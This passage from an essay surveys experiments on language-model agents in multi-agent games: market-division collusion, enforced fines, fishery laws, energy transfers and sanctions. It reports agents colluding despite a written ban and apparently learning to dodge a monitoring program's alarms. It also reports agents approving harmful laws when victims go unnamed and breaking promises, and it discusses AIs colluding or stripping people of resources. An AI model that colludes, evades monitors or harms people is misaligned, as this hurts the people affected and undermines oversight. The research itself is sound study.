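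AIs could follow a kinder rule, like the strategy in Glass's tournament that treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shared. With Glass's payoffs, a player would forfeit about five times as much by losing one partner who follows this strategy as it would gain by exploiting someone who always shares. A few players following the strategy could therefore protect many who always share, as long as the exploiters wanted to deal with the protectors. The strategy came third, but the second-place strategy took everything from players who always shared, so success in the tournament didn't depend on protecting them.

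Perhaps people could take part through AI systems they trust. Tennenholtz's programs already act for human users, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators could audit such code. This seems feasible for everyday trade, since a person's agent could show its code as easily as any other agent.

Agreements about who controls the world's resources would be harder to make. People would first need to know that their AI was loyal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell a fair design for a joint successor from one that would cheat them. People could ask several AIs to check one another, but Duclaux and colleagues warn that knowing more about each other may also make it easier for AIs to collude.

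People would also have to give up some control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get human approval before they make irreversible or very valuable commitments. But if a person can veto a deal at the last moment, their agent can't prove that it will carry out the deal, and a program like FairBot would defect. People could approve the terms in advance and give up the veto, but they couldn't then stop a mistake in the deals that matter most.

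Even a loyal representative that other AIs trusted completely couldn't give people bargaining power they lacked. Tennenholtz's theorem guarantees players only what the others can't take from them. If AIs could take everything, people would get only what the AIs chose to give. Trusted AI representatives would therefore help most if people used them early, while AIs still needed something people could withhold.

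## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on AI agents. In a typical experiment, several copies of a language model play a game for tokens. Each copy reads the rules and the history of play, then writes its next move. The results become outdated quickly because companies keep replacing the models.

There is good evidence that AI agents obey rules that somebody else enforces. Some models also choose to join a group with enforceable rules, while others stay out. But there is very little evidence that agents will give up something of their own to make others obey, and institutions with no outside enforcer depend on members who are willing to do this.

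### Obeying rules that someone else enforces

An agent that joins an existing community has to work out its rules. *Reading the Room* (October 2026) tested language models in communities that enforced a rule but also had habits that made no difference. The models tended to copy both. The experimenters then made the pointless habits expensive. An agent that understood the community should have dropped them and kept following the rule, but nearly all the models became worse at following the rule as well, and did worse at their tasks. They had apparently been imitating the community without knowing which behavior mattered.

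Putting a rule in writing doesn't guarantee that agents will obey it either. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, and a larger total supply of a product lowered its price. The firms couldn't talk, but they could see each other's past output. If each left one product to its rival, both could sell at higher prices. The experiment tested whether the agents would collude by dividing the market, rather than by fixing prices.

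The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some pairs mixed two of these models. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions. Some firms had no rules, and others had a ban on collusion in their instructions. In the remaining runs, a program looked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspension:

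| Share of runs with | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, they colluded more with the ban than without it. A fine, by contrast, deters a firm if the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is at least the profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 a round and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the fine has to be at least 400.

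The program imposed 427 fines and took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, whereas nobody cheats when the medieval judge's system works. The program also tracked two of the measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid its alarms. Their total profits fell by 16 percent, which suggests that they did compete harder, but fines may explain some of the drop.

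A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, sets out the theory. Training may leave agents with goals that their developers didn't intend, so designers should make obedience serve those goals, whatever they are. The experiment supports this for agents that want profit and can't interfere with the enforcer, but an agent that didn't care about money would have no reason to avoid a fine.

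### Which failures rules repair

Han (2026) found in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* that penalties don't work when nobody can tell whether an agent has broken a rule. Han simulated a group in which some members could gain by making false reports. When an inspector checked one report in ten, the group's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 53.5 percent. Giving members better information without any checks raised it only to 40 percent. But when a check couldn't reveal whether a report was false, none of the four penalties Han tried had any effect.

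The agents in that simulation were simple programs. When Han gave Llama and Mistral language models a similar choice, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no lying to deter. The simulation is therefore evidence about agents that respond to incentives, and these models may not respond to them.

Most of Han's other experiments concern groups whose members want the same thing but have to combine what they know. In one, the group had to find the right answer among 12 using 16 clues divided among its members. The rules required each member to record its clues in a standard form. A program then checked the records against the original clues and combined them in a table. Over 50 trials, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did 58 percentage points better under these rules than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did without them, because some clues never reached the larger model.

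In three other tasks, more capable models needed the rules less, because the rules only organized information that a good enough model could sort out for itself. The rules added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot, though Han ran only ten trials per condition. Better models may therefore make some rules of this kind unnecessary. They would still need rules where their interests conflict, because understanding the prisoner's dilemma better doesn't reduce the gain from defecting.

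### Making rules and bargains

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) reports what happened when AI agents could write their own laws. The experiment builds on GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) in which agents share a resource such as a fishery and lose it if they take too much. In the original experiments, smaller models usually used the resource up.

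Rehm's version has five agents and a lake that holds up to 100 fish. Whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to the lake's limit. Each agent needs seven fish a round for 12 rounds. Any agent can propose a law, written as a short program, that caps catches, for example, or shares out savings. If a majority approves it, the software enforces it from then on. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each condition. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

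| What the lake can support | Without laws | With the agents' own laws |
|---|---|---|
| **All five agents, with fish to spare** | 52.5% | 75% |
| **All five agents, with nothing to spare** | 5% | 5% |
| **Only four agents by the end** | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. The need to eat is new, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Even without laws, at least one agent lasted to the end in 72.5 percent of runs when fish were plentiful.

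When there wasn't enough for everyone, a group could survive by removing a member. Agents often proposed this but nearly always voted it down if the ballot named who would be removed. Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing the savings. Letting agents reason for longer raised the rate by as much, but every successful group in that condition removed somebody.

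Rehm then put one removal law to a vote in several forms. Agents approved it 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the later removal mentioned it in their reasons, so most of them understood what the law would do. This is worrying for anyone who depends on the goodwill of AI voters, because a law can harm people without naming them, as a heavy land tax does when it drives people out of their homes.

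Other agents came up with bargains nobody had suggested to them. In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang ran 24 simulated worlds with GPT and DeepSeek models, each with six agents and lasting 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus a small amount for each use of its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn between 14 and 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but only three puzzles were available each day. Agents could send messages, elect a leader and give one another energy. They had no instructions to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

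In the 12 main worlds, agents transferred energy 86 times. In 34 cases the recipient couldn't otherwise have paid the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Agents also made loans and traded votes for access to work. One candidate promised a supporter a puzzle, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others, and then admitted breaking the promise. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang counted 54 promises of work, of which agents kept 15 and clearly broke two. Many promises never came due because candidates who lost had no work to hand out.

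In half of the main worlds, leaders assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the leader had no power and the software assigned them at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more work and made the group less equal, but their worlds had fewer days when nobody received work, and the longest period any agent went without work was shorter.

The researchers supplied the elections and the means of transferring energy, so the agents invented bargains but not the institution in which they made them. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any work to do, where agents made no transfers, and concluded that exchange requires production. A single world is weak evidence for this, especially because none of its agents ran out of energy, so none had an urgent reason to ask for any.

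Unequal power can also ruin a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026), four agents drew on a pool of $120. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full for up to 12 rounds, but it collapsed earlier and more often when power was more unequal. This is a bad sign for people living alongside much stronger agents, though the game had only AI players, and stronger agents might treat people differently.

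### Choosing to join a group with rules

Agents may obey or write rules when an experiment gives them no alternative, yet stay out of a rule-bound group when they can. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several institutions that agents could use or ignore. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. They told every agent to maximize its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, first on average and then in a simulation where more successful models replaced less successful ones:

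| Institution | All models | After less successful models lose ground |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Records of each new partner's past behavior** | 23–32% | – |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **A mediator that plays for those who accept it** | 70% | 100% |
| **A contract that moves payoffs between players** | 80% | 100% |

Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Such a contract could make a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner. The defector would then get 1 instead of 3, and its partner would get 2 instead of 0. Each agent would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

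The agents wrote such contracts themselves and voted on them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often. This is the best evidence that selfish agents will choose to bind themselves when they expect to profit. But the agents knew that the software would enforce the contract perfectly and at no cost. Each combination of models played each game only three times under each institution, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one combination.

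Records performed poorly, which is surprising because the law merchant model relies on them. Play continued long enough, on average, to make cooperation an equilibrium. Yet agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no history. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o also often failed to reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where they had no conflict of interest.

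An older experiment, reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gave agents a more direct choice. It adapted the game in which human subjects chose between a group that had punishments and rewards and one that had neither. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

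| Model | Joined the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 100% | 11.1 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| **o1-preview** | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 42.9% | 9.3 |
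| **o1-mini** | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They generally joined the group with sanctions less often and contributed less. In 69 percent of its decisions, o1-mini contributed no more than a quarter of its tokens. The medium version of o3-mini always joined but contributed only about half its tokens, so joining a group doesn't guarantee that an agent will do what the group needs.

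Most models were run five times, but o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini were run only once. Later results also cast doubt on reasoning as the explanation. In *CoopEval*, models without extended reasoning also defected when there was no institution, and in Rehm's hardest condition, extra reasoning helped groups survive. The instructions may matter more, since Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximize their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

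### Paying to uphold rules

In the market, lake and contract experiments, software enforced the rules, so the agents didn't have to use their own resources to do it. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could police one another, which would require agents to be willing to use their resources this way, or someone to pay them to.

The newest evidence is discouraging. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) used AI agents to repeat the experiment in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. (A level-k player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do.) The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents.

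The agents spent tokens to punish others, but they punished those who contributed more. Some people do the same, and revenge may be why. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the agents' behavior, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted how much it gave out in the next. Spending tokens to punish is therefore poor evidence by itself that an agent is upholding a rule, and researchers also have to look at whom it punishes.

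In the 2025 experiment, agents in the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. People in the original study punished 1.66 times for every reward, but all the models used rewards more often than punishments, and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone.

This could make cooperation fragile. If all seven agents are in the same group, one that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free rider loses 18, which cancels the gain. With rewards alone, every contributor would have to receive about 16 tokens more than a free rider in every round to have the same effect. The threat of punishment requires no spending as long as everyone contributes, but rewards have to continue.

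The models that gave rewards were spending their own tokens, so they weren't simply obeying. But if every member gives every other member a token, nobody ends up poorer. A better test would be whether agents still punish free riders, as people do, when punishing leaves them worse off overall.

### Why advanced agents might behave differently

The agents in these experiments own nothing that lasts, because their tokens disappear when a run ends, so they can't fear for their savings in the way Assadi's argument requires. Zhang and Shang found that it matters a great deal whether property has consequences. In four worlds where running out of energy did no harm, agents still competed hard for work but made only one transfer. In matching worlds where they needed energy to keep going, they made 41 transfers.

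Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents different rules and observing what develops. One setting would be MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents. The agents' operators would earn credits when their agents review papers and spend credits to submit papers. Credits that carried over from one paper to the next would give participants more to lose than tokens in a 15-round game. But the credits would belong to the operators, so the experiment would still not show how an agent protects its own property.

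Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma and about what decent people do. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly why models did best in that game. A model that cooperates because it recognizes a famous puzzle may not cooperate in an unfamiliar situation with the same payoffs. A model's preference for rewards over punishment also may not reflect a judgment about which works better.

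The agents' goals come from their training and instructions, and small changes in wording can have large effects. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, a sentence about duty to the community led Rehm's agents to accept their own removal 91 percent of the time. A sentence about self-interest reduced that to 2.5 percent. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when agents were told that removal required proof of a violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the victim would die. An advanced agent with firm goals might be much harder to sway, which would be reassuring only if its goals accommodated people.

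Finally, the agents couldn't overpower whatever enforced the rules. The firms could avoid fines by competing, but they couldn't disable the program that imposed them. Fishing agents could vote against a law but couldn't ignore one that had passed. A closer test of the argument about human property would give some agents the power to rob members who produce nothing and measure whether the others would pay to prevent the robbery.
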